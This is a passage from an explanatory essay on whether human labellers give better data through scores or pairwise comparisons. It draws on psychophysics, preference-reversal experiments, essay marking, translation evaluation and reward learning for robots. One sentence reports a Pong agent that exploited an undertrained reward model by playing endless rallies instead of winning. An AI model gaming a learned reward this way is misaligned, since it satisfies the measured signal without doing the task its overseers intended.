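| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Comparisons gave better rankings than scores in all three tasks. Scores had very slightly lower squared error on spelling, which fits that task's noise ratio being so close to break-even.

The results for distances are odd because a tau of 0.09 means that the averaged scores put only about 54% of pairs in the right order, yet individual workers' scores were right 80% of the time. This may be because one worker's wild guesses can change an average a lot. But the 2014 version gave the scorers' error on this task as 46%, not 20%, and its estimation results were the same. Those results fit an error of 46% much better, so the large advantage for comparing distances may come from data that the researchers later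 corrected. The 2014 version also reported a lower error for comparing than for scoring on advertising lines, 29% against 31%, which made comparing more accurate in all seven tasks.

### Why one item at a time is hard to judge

A person who can always tell two tones apart may still be unable to name either of them. Psychologists study this with absolute identification, in which a listener hears one tone from a known set and says which one it is. In the experiments George Miller reviewed in 1956, listeners never confused two or three pitches and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

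Miller measured the limit in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely options. The listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six pitches apart, however many pitches there were. The limit was about five levels for loudness and four for saltiness, and it averaged 6.5 levels across the qualities he reviewed. Spreading the pitches over a much wider range made little difference.

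A finer scale does not help much either. In another experiment, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others only with the positions that actually occurred. Both sets of answers carried about 3.25 bits of information, enough to distinguish nine or ten positions.

A score out of 100 may therefore have only five to ten usable levels, but a comparison has only two, so Miller's limit alone does not make comparing better. The limit also rises when items differ in several ways. People who rated tones on six separate qualities conveyed 7.2 bits in total, enough for about 150 categories. A labeller who grades a robot separately on speed, care and tidiness could likewise convey more than one who gives a single overall grade.

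Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, explain the limit by supposing that people judge each item relative to the one before. If a listener has just learned that the last tone was number 4, and the next sounds two steps louder, she answers 6. In their model, the difference she perceives between tone *n* and the tone before it is

$$D_{n,n-1} = A \ln\left(\frac{X_n}{X_{n-1}}\right)$$

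where *X* is the physical intensity and *A* is a constant for the sense involved. Traces of earlier differences mix with the current one:

$$D^{C}_{n,n-1} = D_{n,n-1} + \alpha_1 D_{n-1,n-2} + \alpha_2 D_{n-2,n-3} + \cdots$$

Each weight α lies between 0 and 1. The listener combines this mixture with the correct answer for the previous tone. Most of the noise enters when she turns the result into one of the allowed answers, so spacing the tones further apart barely helps.

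The traces explain why people's answers lean towards the item they have just judged and away from the items before that, a pattern that earlier models had trouble with. If the last tone was loud, it was probably louder than the one before it, so the leftover difference is positive and pushes the next answer up, towards the last tone. If the tone before last was the loud one, the leftover difference is probably negative and pushes the next answer down, away from that loud tone.

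Stewart and Chater tested whether the previous item only biases people or also helps them. Listeners identified eight levels of loudness, with each sound presented at random as a pure tone or a hiss. When a hiss followed a tone, or a tone followed a hiss, the previous sound influenced the answer less. The listeners also became less accurate, as the model predicts, because the loudness of a hiss is hard to compare with that of a tone. If the previous sound had only been a source of bias, they should have become more accurate.

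Other evidence suggests that people do keep some kind of lasting scale. When experimenters changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, people's judgements still leaned towards the previous day's scale. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected that the model does not predict how long people take to answer. They had also found that people are more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could reproduce only by fitting other results less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this effect when fitted to individual trials, although it underestimates its size. A later paper, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, presents two further experiments as evidence against relative judgement in this task.

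If Stewart and colleagues are right, a labeller who scores an item is also comparing it, but with whatever she saw last. Showing her two items together lets the experimenter choose the comparison, and she doesn't have to remember the earlier item.

Comparing loses some of this advantage when people cannot see the items together. In *How do people order stimuli?* (Kemp and Grace, 2014), people put lines in order of length or estimated each line as a percentage of its card's width. Estimating was faster than ordering when there were more lines or when people could see only one at a time. In two other experiments, people who could choose how to assess lines or photographs rarely chose to rank them.

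Kemp and Grace's explanation is that it is hard to add a new item to a remembered order. Someone who remembers only that Anne is taller than Brenda, and Brenda taller than Carla, can't place a newcomer without recalling how tall each of them was, whereas someone who remembers the three heights can do it immediately. Ordering a long list is harder than choosing between two items, but a labeller who watches two long videos one after the other could have the same difficulty.

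### Judging employees, pictures and toxic comments

*Is It All Relative?*, a review by Goffin and Olson, covers ratings of employees' performance, people's attitudes and their personality traits, which are less tidy tasks than naming tones. They found evidence that ratings are more valid when raters judge a person relative to other people than when the scale mentions nobody else. Scales that mention nobody else are still the usual choice in these fields. However, a relative rating can still be a number, such as how far above or below average an employee is, so the review is good evidence for giving raters a point of comparison but weaker evidence for replacing scores with choices between two people.

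In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by comparing items and by scoring them on a five-point scale, and they used the scale very differently. One annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items, while another did so for 81%. Rankings from comparisons were also closer to the group's consensus. Individual annotators' correlations with it ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. But these ranges overlap, and agreement with the consensus does not prove that the consensus is right.

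Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs people see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people chose which of two captions fitted its image better, and on average any two of them agreed on 95% of the pairs. But many of the pairs contained one good match and one bad one, and people are likely to agree when the difference is that clear.

*Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) studies labels such as whether an online comment is toxic. Usually, several people label each comment and the majority's answer is used. The paper instead has people pick the more toxic of two comments and turns their choices into values using Elo, the chess rating system. Comparisons gave more accurate labels under most conditions, and the majority vote tended to amplify any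 bias the raters shared.

Despite the title, the crowd in this accuracy test was simulated. Each simulated rater perceived a comment's toxicity at some level, then either gave the comment a yes-or-no label or compared it with another. The result mainly shows how much information a yes-or-no label loses. It does not show that people find comparing easier, and a score from 0 to 100 would have been harder for comparisons to beat.

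### Marking essays and interpreters

Schools have tried comparing on a larger scale. In England, commercial services use comparative judgement to assess children's writing. Teachers or examiners read two pieces of work and choose the better one, and software fits the Bradley–Terry model to many such choices. Supporters say that a quick overall judgement draws on expertise that a marking scheme cannot capture.

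Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether comparing itself helps. They used English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Examiners had marked each essay several times and had also judged the essays in pairs. Benton and Gallacher turned the marks into artificial comparisons, fitted the same statistical model to both sets of comparisons, and checked how well the results predicted the pupils' performance on other assessments. The artificial comparisons predicted it as well as the real ones.

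Ordinary marking relies on one examiner, while comparative judgement normally combines many judges' opinions. It also uses a statistical model to correct for differences in the essays that each essay is compared with. Benton and Gallacher concluded that these two features explain its advantage, and that putting two essays side by side adds nothing by itself. Tim Gill tested this further in *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks*. In four small studies, individual comparisons computed from marks predicted other exam results better than judges' individual comparisons did. Marks may have done better only because the other exam results were also marks.

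The examination board's researchers now seem to treat comparing as one of several ways to collect many opinions. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) consider it alongside ranking and simpler marking that only assigns levels.

The editorial of *Comparative Judgement in educational assessment* (2022), a special issue of the Cambridge journal Research Matters, describes two further problems. Some judges could not decide between exam scripts as a whole, so they went back to marking each one and adding up the marks, despite instructions not to. Judges also treated a blank answer as worse than a wrong one, although both would earn the same mark. The editorial suggests that comparing suits work that varies in quality better than answers that are either right or wrong.

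Published reliability figures for comparative judgement can also mislead. Some systems are adaptive: the software pairs essays that look similar in quality on the results so far, because close comparisons are more informative. But suppose that, by chance, one of two equally good essays wins its first comparison and the other loses. The software then pairs the first with strong essays and the second with weak ones, so it may never collect the comparisons that would correct the mistake. The fitted values spread too far apart, which inflates the usual reliability coefficient because it is calculated as if this spread reflected real differences in quality. The assessment researcher Tom Bramley found in simulations that the coefficient can be high even when judges choose at random. The remedy is to check the results against those of a second, independent group of judges.

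In a study of how to assess interpreting, scoring did better overall than comparing on validity, reliability, practicality and acceptability to the judges. Forty students of interpreting, half of them postgraduates, judged 40 recordings of other students interpreting between English and Chinese. They first compared recordings in pairs and then, three weeks later, scored each one against written criteria. The judges therefore already knew the recordings when they scored them, which may have helped. Comparing also required them to remember one recording while listening to another, and the recordings lasted between two and a half and four minutes on average.

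### Why translation researchers went back to scores

Researchers in machine translation have switched from scores to comparisons and back again. Their main annual contest, WMT, at first had people grade each translated sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the source sentence's meaning it keeps. In 2007 the organisers also tried having people rank several translations of the same sentence. Callison-Burch and colleagues reported the results in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2007).

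| Judgement | Two people agree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, from 1 to 5 | 40% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Adequacy, from 1 to 5 | 38% | 20% | 0.23 |
| Which translation is better, or a tie | 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ranking did better, though its kappa of 0.37 is still low. The comparison is also slightly biased against grades, because it treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 5. The organisers dropped the grades the next year, and ranking became the contest's main method.

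Rankings also had drawbacks. They show which system won, but not whether its translations were good or better than those of last year's winner. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and agreement between judges remained low.

Graham and colleagues (2013) proposed a different way of scoring, later called direct assessment, in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. A person rates one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. Software then rescales each person's scores to the same average and spread, so that harsh and lenient judges count equally. Researchers also include deliberately damaged copies of some translations, and the software discards the work of anyone who does not reliably score these lower than the originals. WMT tried the method alongside ranking in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017.

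This history shows that scoring can work well once researchers deal with calibration and careless workers. But the scale, the statistics and the quality checks all changed together, so it doesn't show how much the format itself mattered. Researchers could have added similar checks to the rankings.

Direct assessment also had weaknesses when crowd workers did it. Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark each error in a translation and rate its severity. The translators' ranking of the best systems differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations, which the crowd had not always ranked first. In 2024 WMT adopted error span annotation as its main method. The annotator highlights the errors, labels each as minor or major, and then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100. She can base that score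 on the errors she found, not just on the last translation she saw.

### Formats between a score and a comparison

A labeller can also score several items while looking at them together. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) developed a method of this kind in *RankME*, for judging sentences written by computer programs. People see several programs' sentences for the same input and give each one a number relative to a reference sentence, whose value the researchers have fixed. If the reference is worth 100, a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200. The researchers found that this gave more consistent ratings than the usual method. It also records the size of each difference, which a plain choice does not, and lets people rely less on a remembered scale because they can compare the items on screen.

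Best–worst scaling gets more information from each answer than a comparison of two items does. The labeller sees four items, A, B, C and D, and picks the best and the worst. If she picks A as best and D as worst, she has settled five of the six possible pairs, all except B against C. An item's value is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) tested the method in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, where people judged how positive or negative words and phrases are. With the same total number of answers, best–worst scaling gave more reliable values than a rating scale. However, an answer about four items takes more reading than a score for one, so an equal number of answers does not mean equal effort.

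The format may matter less if labellers can give enough answers. Fageot and colleagues simulated labelling with equal budgets and found that comparisons, ratings and a mixture of the two recovered the items' values almost equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

### When comparing wins

Comparing helps most when people can skip the step of measuring each item. They can see which of two circles is bigger without estimating either area, and hear which of two notes is higher without knowing either pitch. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, these tasks showed the clearest gains. To judge which of two paragraphs has more misspelled words, a worker still has to count the mistakes in both, and comparing was barely more accurate there. The examiners who went back to adding up marks were also measuring each item before comparing.

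The items also have to be short enough to take in together, or at least in quick succession. Comparing is more attractive when each labeller judges only a few items, because there are too few scores to work out how she uses the scale. If she judges hundreds, software can correct for her harshness, but not if her standard drifts as she goes. Scores are the better choice when someone needs to know whether the best item is good enough, or whether this year's items are better than last year's.

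Pairs of one- or two-second robot clips meet most of these conditions. Two long chatbot answers are harder to compare. A labeller can often tell at a glance which is better written, but to find out which is more accurate she has to check the facts in both, which is most of the work of scoring them.

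## Experiments in which the form of the question changes the preference

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of gambles for which people often choose one gamble but give the other the higher number. The experiments on accuracy treat a score and a comparison as measurements of the same hidden value, one perhaps noisier than the other. If that were right, people would reverse their preferences this way only through occasional errors.

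### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In one pair, the safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose between the gambles in each pair. Later they saw the gambles one at a time and put a price on each.

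| Experiment | Participants | Of those choosing the safe bet, share pricing the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, share pricing the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary stakes | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary stakes | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real stakes | 14 | 56% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of choices, pooled over participants. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. They felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

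Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern. If people had one true preference and sometimes misreported it when choosing or pricing, the first experiment's results would require *p*(1 − *p*) to be 0.295, where *p* is the chance that the safe bet is truly preferred. That product cannot exceed 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The students' selling prices averaged $3.56 above what the gambles were worth for the long shots and 7 cents below for the safe bets. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this explanation. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced it higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes had almost no correlation with which gamble they chose (−0.03). The amounts they could lose affected their choices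 but not their prices.

In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a roulette wheel, paid out winnings, and reminded participants of their earlier answers before the final ones. They published part of an interview with a student who chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He priced the first gamble at 400 each time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could sell him the second for 550, let him swap it for the first, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither gamble and have lost 150 points, and the round could begin again. The experimenters explained this "money pump" to participants who resisted changing their answers. Of the 11 they interviewed, 6 changed an answer after a little persuasion, 3 changed only after hearing about the money pump, and 2 refused.

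In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to remove the effect by changing the method in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Collins and James (2015), the effect persisted in all their variations. Paying people according to their answers even seemed to make reversals more common, though that depends on how one counts them.

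### Weights that depend on the task

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that people reverse their preferences mainly because they overprice long shots, rather than because their preferences are circular. Their explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people give the amounts in a gamble more weight when pricing it than when choosing between gambles.

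In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, published in 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic gave a more general account, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. They compared choosing with matching, where a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. Suppose camera A scores 90 for quality and costs $500, while camera B scores 70 and costs $300. A shopper says A would have to cost $420 to be as attractive as B. She has valued 20 points of quality at $120, or $6 a point, so she should prefer B when A costs $500. But when she has to choose, she takes A, which makes sense only if a point is worth at least $10 to her. Quality matters most to her, and choosing gives the most important attribute extra weight. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic call this the prominence effect.

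A reward function needs this kind of exchange rate, for example between broken glasses and seconds saved. If the rate depends on how the question is asked, a reward model fitted to choices can differ from one fitted to numbers, no matter how much data is used for each.

Labellers seldom name prices, however, and ordinary ratings seem to differ less from choices than prices do. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute most often when choosing, less often when rating, and least often when matching or naming a money value. When people judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other, as Cao and colleagues want labellers to do, their answers resembled choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a gamble's attractiveness,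 like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) report that people ranked gambles differently when rating them than when pricing them. The 83% in the first experiment therefore probably overstates how often a score out of ten would contradict a comparison.

The gambling experiments also changed two things at once, because people chose between gambles they saw together but priced each gamble alone. One participant said his assessment of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien separated the two changes in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004). People who evaluated gambles separately favoured the riskier ones whether they chose or named prices, and people who saw them in pairs favoured the less risky ones either way.

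### One dictionary or two

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked everyone for the same kind of answer and varied only what they saw. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say how much they would pay. Some saw two dictionaries, and the others saw only one of them.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
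| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |
| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

The $4 difference between the dictionaries when seen alone could be due to chance, but the change between conditions is far too large for that.

Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Hsee describes attributes like the number of entries as hard to evaluate independently. Someone who sees only one dictionary has to rely on its cover. When she sees both, she can tell that one has twice as many entries, and this matters more to her than the tear.

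To test this explanation, Hsee made a hard attribute easier to judge. One CD player held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and another held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who were told nothing more would pay more for the 20-disc player when each student saw only one player, and more for the 5-disc player when they saw both, though the second difference was only marginally significant. Other students also learned that most players on the market range from 0.002% to 0.012%. They would pay more for the 5-disc player whether they saw one player or both. One sentence about the range let students judge distortion without comparing two players, so telling labellers the range of quality they will see might bring their scores closer to their comparisons.

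Sometimes people clearly judge better when they see the options side by side. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two tableware sets valued the set of 24 intact pieces more highly than the set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more, and they were right, because it contains everything in the smaller set.

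With the CD players, however, few people, if any, could hear the difference between distortions of 0.003% and 0.01%, so buyers who compared the players gave up room for 15 discs in exchange for an improvement they would never notice. The sentence about the range misled buyers in the same way, because it showed how each player compared with others on the market but not what people could hear.

Other cases have no obvious right answer. Hsee describes an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White on settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gives the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gives each of them $500. Most people favoured the first when they saw both, but rated the second higher when they saw one at a time. Comparing the two shows that equality costs the participant $100. But someone who has accepted the $600 may think less about that $100 than about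 the neighbour's $800.

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people make all judgements either jointly, separately or in some mixture of the two. A labeller who compares two clips judges jointly, but the owner of a table-clearing robot will normally watch just one robot. If the owner compared two clips, she might prefer a robot that is half a second faster per plate, a difference she would never notice at home. She might also see that one robot grips the glasses more safely, which she would care about a great deal but couldn't have judged from a single clip.

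### Preferences that go round in a circle

Comparisons can also be inconsistent with one another. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants, unless their IQs differ by 3 points or less, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, with six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

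No scale of values can represent this. If *v* is the value of an applicant, the three preferences require all the differences in brackets to be positive, but they always add up to zero:

$$(v_1 - v_2) + (v_2 - v_3) + (v_3 - v_1) = 0$$

Tversky looked for the same pattern in choices between five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
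| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a slice of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose by the prize when comparing neighbours, but by the chance of winning when comparing a and e. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the 8 whose answers tended to fit this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the 8 chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times.

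Six of the eight students had circular majorities, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 200 of this student's choices gives the five gambles nearly equal values, and predicts that no pair will split more unevenly than about 56 to 44. A reward model would therefore imply that the student hardly cared which gamble he played. When Tversky explained circular preferences to the students, they were almost certain that they had none.

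The experiment shows that such patterns exist but gives little evidence of how common they are, since Tversky picked both the gambles and the students to produce them. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with these gambles, and 6 did so when the chances were further apart. Students choosing by coin flip would meet it about 16% of the time, or about 6 in 36.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that circular majorities don't prove that anyone has circular preferences. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her two of three meeting places each time. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She always picks whichever place is closer to where she has just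 taught, and she teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking changes between days but is consistent on any given day.

If a person always chooses by some consistent ranking, even one that changes from day to day, her choices must satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality:

$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1$$

The limit holds because whenever she ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, she also ranks *x* above *z*. Someone who picks *x* over *y* 90% of the time and *y* over *z* 90% of the time must have both preferences at least 80% of the time, so she must pick *x* over *z* at least that often. The adviser's choices give exactly 1, which is within the limit. For gambles a, c and e, the choices of Tversky's first student give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over it. But with only 20 choices per pair, the standard error is about 0.17, so this excess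 alone could be due to chance.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. The violation rate was close to the 5% expected by chance. Most of the supposed evidence for circular preferences is therefore also consistent with rankings that change.

Someone with circular preferences can still pass the test. If they went round the circle one way half the time and the other way the rest of the time, they would choose 50:50 in every pair. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this approach, which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice, with another way of analysing the same kind of data. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard and Taylor) reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals have circular majorities,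 as his theory predicts, though the adviser has such majorities too.

Better-designed gambles may produce stronger evidence. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7, so all three average $5. The first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations. The same is true of the second compared with the third, and of the third compared with the first. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, which is a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences and chance.

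The dispute matters less for fitting a reward than for a theory of rationality. A Bradley–Terry model gives the adviser's three meeting places equal values whether her preferences are circular or depend on hidden context, such as where she has just taught.

### Constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic argued in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, that people often have no ready-made preference and work one out when asked, and that the question affects which considerations they use. Plott later proposed that people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. On this view, reversals are mistakes that people make with unfamiliar questions and gradually outgrow.

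The best evidence for Plott's view comes from experiments with repeated markets. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect reversals inside and outside markets. Collins and James say that reversals became less frequent in these experiments. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as you would expect from careless mistakes. But bidders who repeatedly see what others pay may be moving towards the market price without learning anything about their own tastes.

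Experience and incentives have been less effective without a market. The casino patrons still reversed their preferences, and so did the students who played for real money. Tversky's students spent five weeks on the same gambles, knowing that they would play one of their choices each session. The interviews fit either view, because the six participants who quickly changed an answer may have discovered a mistake or given in to the experimenter.

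If Plott is right, scores and comparisons should converge as labellers gain experience, and a project could discard the early answers and use whichever format is cheaper. But practice alone may not be enough for labellers to discover what they want. Unlike a trader, who loses money by setting a bad price, a labeller who picks the worse clip usually loses nothing and may never see the robot she helped to train.

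If Slovic is right, there may be no underlying preference for a better format to recover, and neither scores nor comparisons can be trusted in general. It then makes sense to ask the question in the form closest to how the answer will be used. This suggests showing both robots if the owner is choosing between them, but one clip at a time if the owner will see only one robot, with enough background to make speeds and breakage rates meaningful. Asking some labellers each way would also show where the two formats disagree, as ratings and rankings of language models' answers sometimes do. The owner could then decide directly how many broken glasses half a second is worth.

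## Experiments that train AI systems on scores and on comparisons

The format of a question can affect a trained system by changing both the answers people give and how well software learns from those answers. Experiments with artificial labels, computed from a known reward, measure only the second effect. Experiments with human labels measure both effects together, but they are much rarer. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of preference-based methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods on people other than themselves.

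### Robots and games trained on comparisons

In deep learning, the case for comparisons goes back to Christiano and colleagues. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. They made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between half an hour and five hours. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, but the researchers themselves taught a one-legged robot to do them with about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

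To measure the effect of human mistakes, they also trained agents on error-free labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents needed between one and two times as many human labels as error-free labels to get the same result. On Atari games, agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer error-free labels.

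In two cases people beat the program, both times by departing from the official reward. Contractors who labelled clips of a four-legged robot had instructions to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, whereas the game only rewards a completed pass. All the human results are rough, because each comes from a single training run and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks.

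The researchers compared the two formats using labels generated by a program. In one version, the program reported each clip's true total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number by least squares. In the other, the program reported only which clip had the higher total. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On Atari, the formats often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better. None of the human labellers gave scores, so these results don't test the researchers' impression that people find comparing easier.

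Exact scores contain at least as much information as comparisons, so the problem with the robots must come from how the software learned from the scores. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the rewards varied too much in scale. Suppose a clip of a clumsy robot earns 5 and a clip of a skilled one earns 500. If the reward model is 10% out on both, the squared errors are 0.25 and 2,500, so the skilled robot's clip almost entirely determines the fit. On Atari they clipped the rewards, which removed most of this variation. Marks out of ten don't vary by a factor of 100 either, so the robot result is weak evidence of how well human scores would work.

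In either format, the results depend on what people see and when they label it. Agents learned more per comparison when the clips were longer, but less per frame. Labellers needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. When the researchers collected labels only at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to win any, so it played endless rallies.

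### Training robots on ratings

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), twenty participants each spent 30 minutes rating single clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order. They made 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. Since each comparison involves two clips, they got through more clips per minute when comparing.

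Participants found comparing more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt they did it less well. Yet they liked the two formats equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

The robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons at running and better at swimming. A third group of participants trained a robot to do a backflip. Both formats worked, and the researchers thought the flip trained on ratings looked better. But each task had only six or seven participants, and the researchers were judging their own method. They also report that ratings did better among the three most successful participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because those participants were chosen by their results.

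White and colleagues criticise comparisons for carrying only one bit of information, but a choice between "good" and "bad" can't carry more than one bit either. The mathematics of their method shows how close the two formats are. The software rescales each clip's predicted return to a number *R* between 0 and 1, and divides this range into classes with boundaries *B*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *B*<sub>1</sub> and so on up to 1. The predicted chance that a person puts the clip in class *i* is

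$$P(i) \propto e^{-k(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})}$$

where *k* reflects how consistent people are. With just two classes and one boundary *B* between them, this simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(R - B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a comparison between the clip and an imaginary clip at the boundary. In effect, the participants compared two visible clips in one half of the study and compared a single clip with a mental standard in the other half. Using a mental standard saved time and did no obvious harm over 30 minutes, but the standard might drift over longer periods. White and colleagues list fatigue and inconsistency as open problems.

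The software adjusts for harsh and lenient raters by setting the boundaries between classes to match how often each person used each class. If someone calls 30 out of 100 clips bad, the software puts the upper boundary of "bad" between the 30th and 31st lowest predictions.

More classes might have helped. When one of the researchers rated clips of the running robot, using three to seven classes worked better than using two or eight. This fits the psychological evidence that people can reliably use only a handful of levels. However, the test involved one person and one task, with three runs for each number of classes.

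Kharyal and colleagues keep the ratings but learn only from their order. At each step, their method takes one clip from every class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. Suppose a person rated three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

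The method uses "soft" ranks for the clips, which can take values between whole numbers, so that an optimiser can improve the ranking gradually. If people never misclassify a clip, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank every clip from a higher class above every clip from a lower one. The method treats rating as a quick way to collect a ranking, so it ignores how far "good" is above "neutral".

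In simulations of six robot tasks, agents trained with this method learned faster on three tasks and reached higher returns on four than agents trained with White and colleagues' method or any of three comparison-based methods. Every method received the same number of labels, which favors comparisons because a person would have to watch twice as many clips to give them. The ratings had an advantage too, because they came from a program that applied fixed boundaries to the true reward, whereas a person might get tired or change their standards.

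Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate 100 clips of one or two robots, choosing their own number of rating classes. The participants used from 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward. Their ratings still trained robots almost as well as artificial ratings did. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they found rating easy. But nobody in the study gave comparisons, which might have been just as easy.

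### When ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagree

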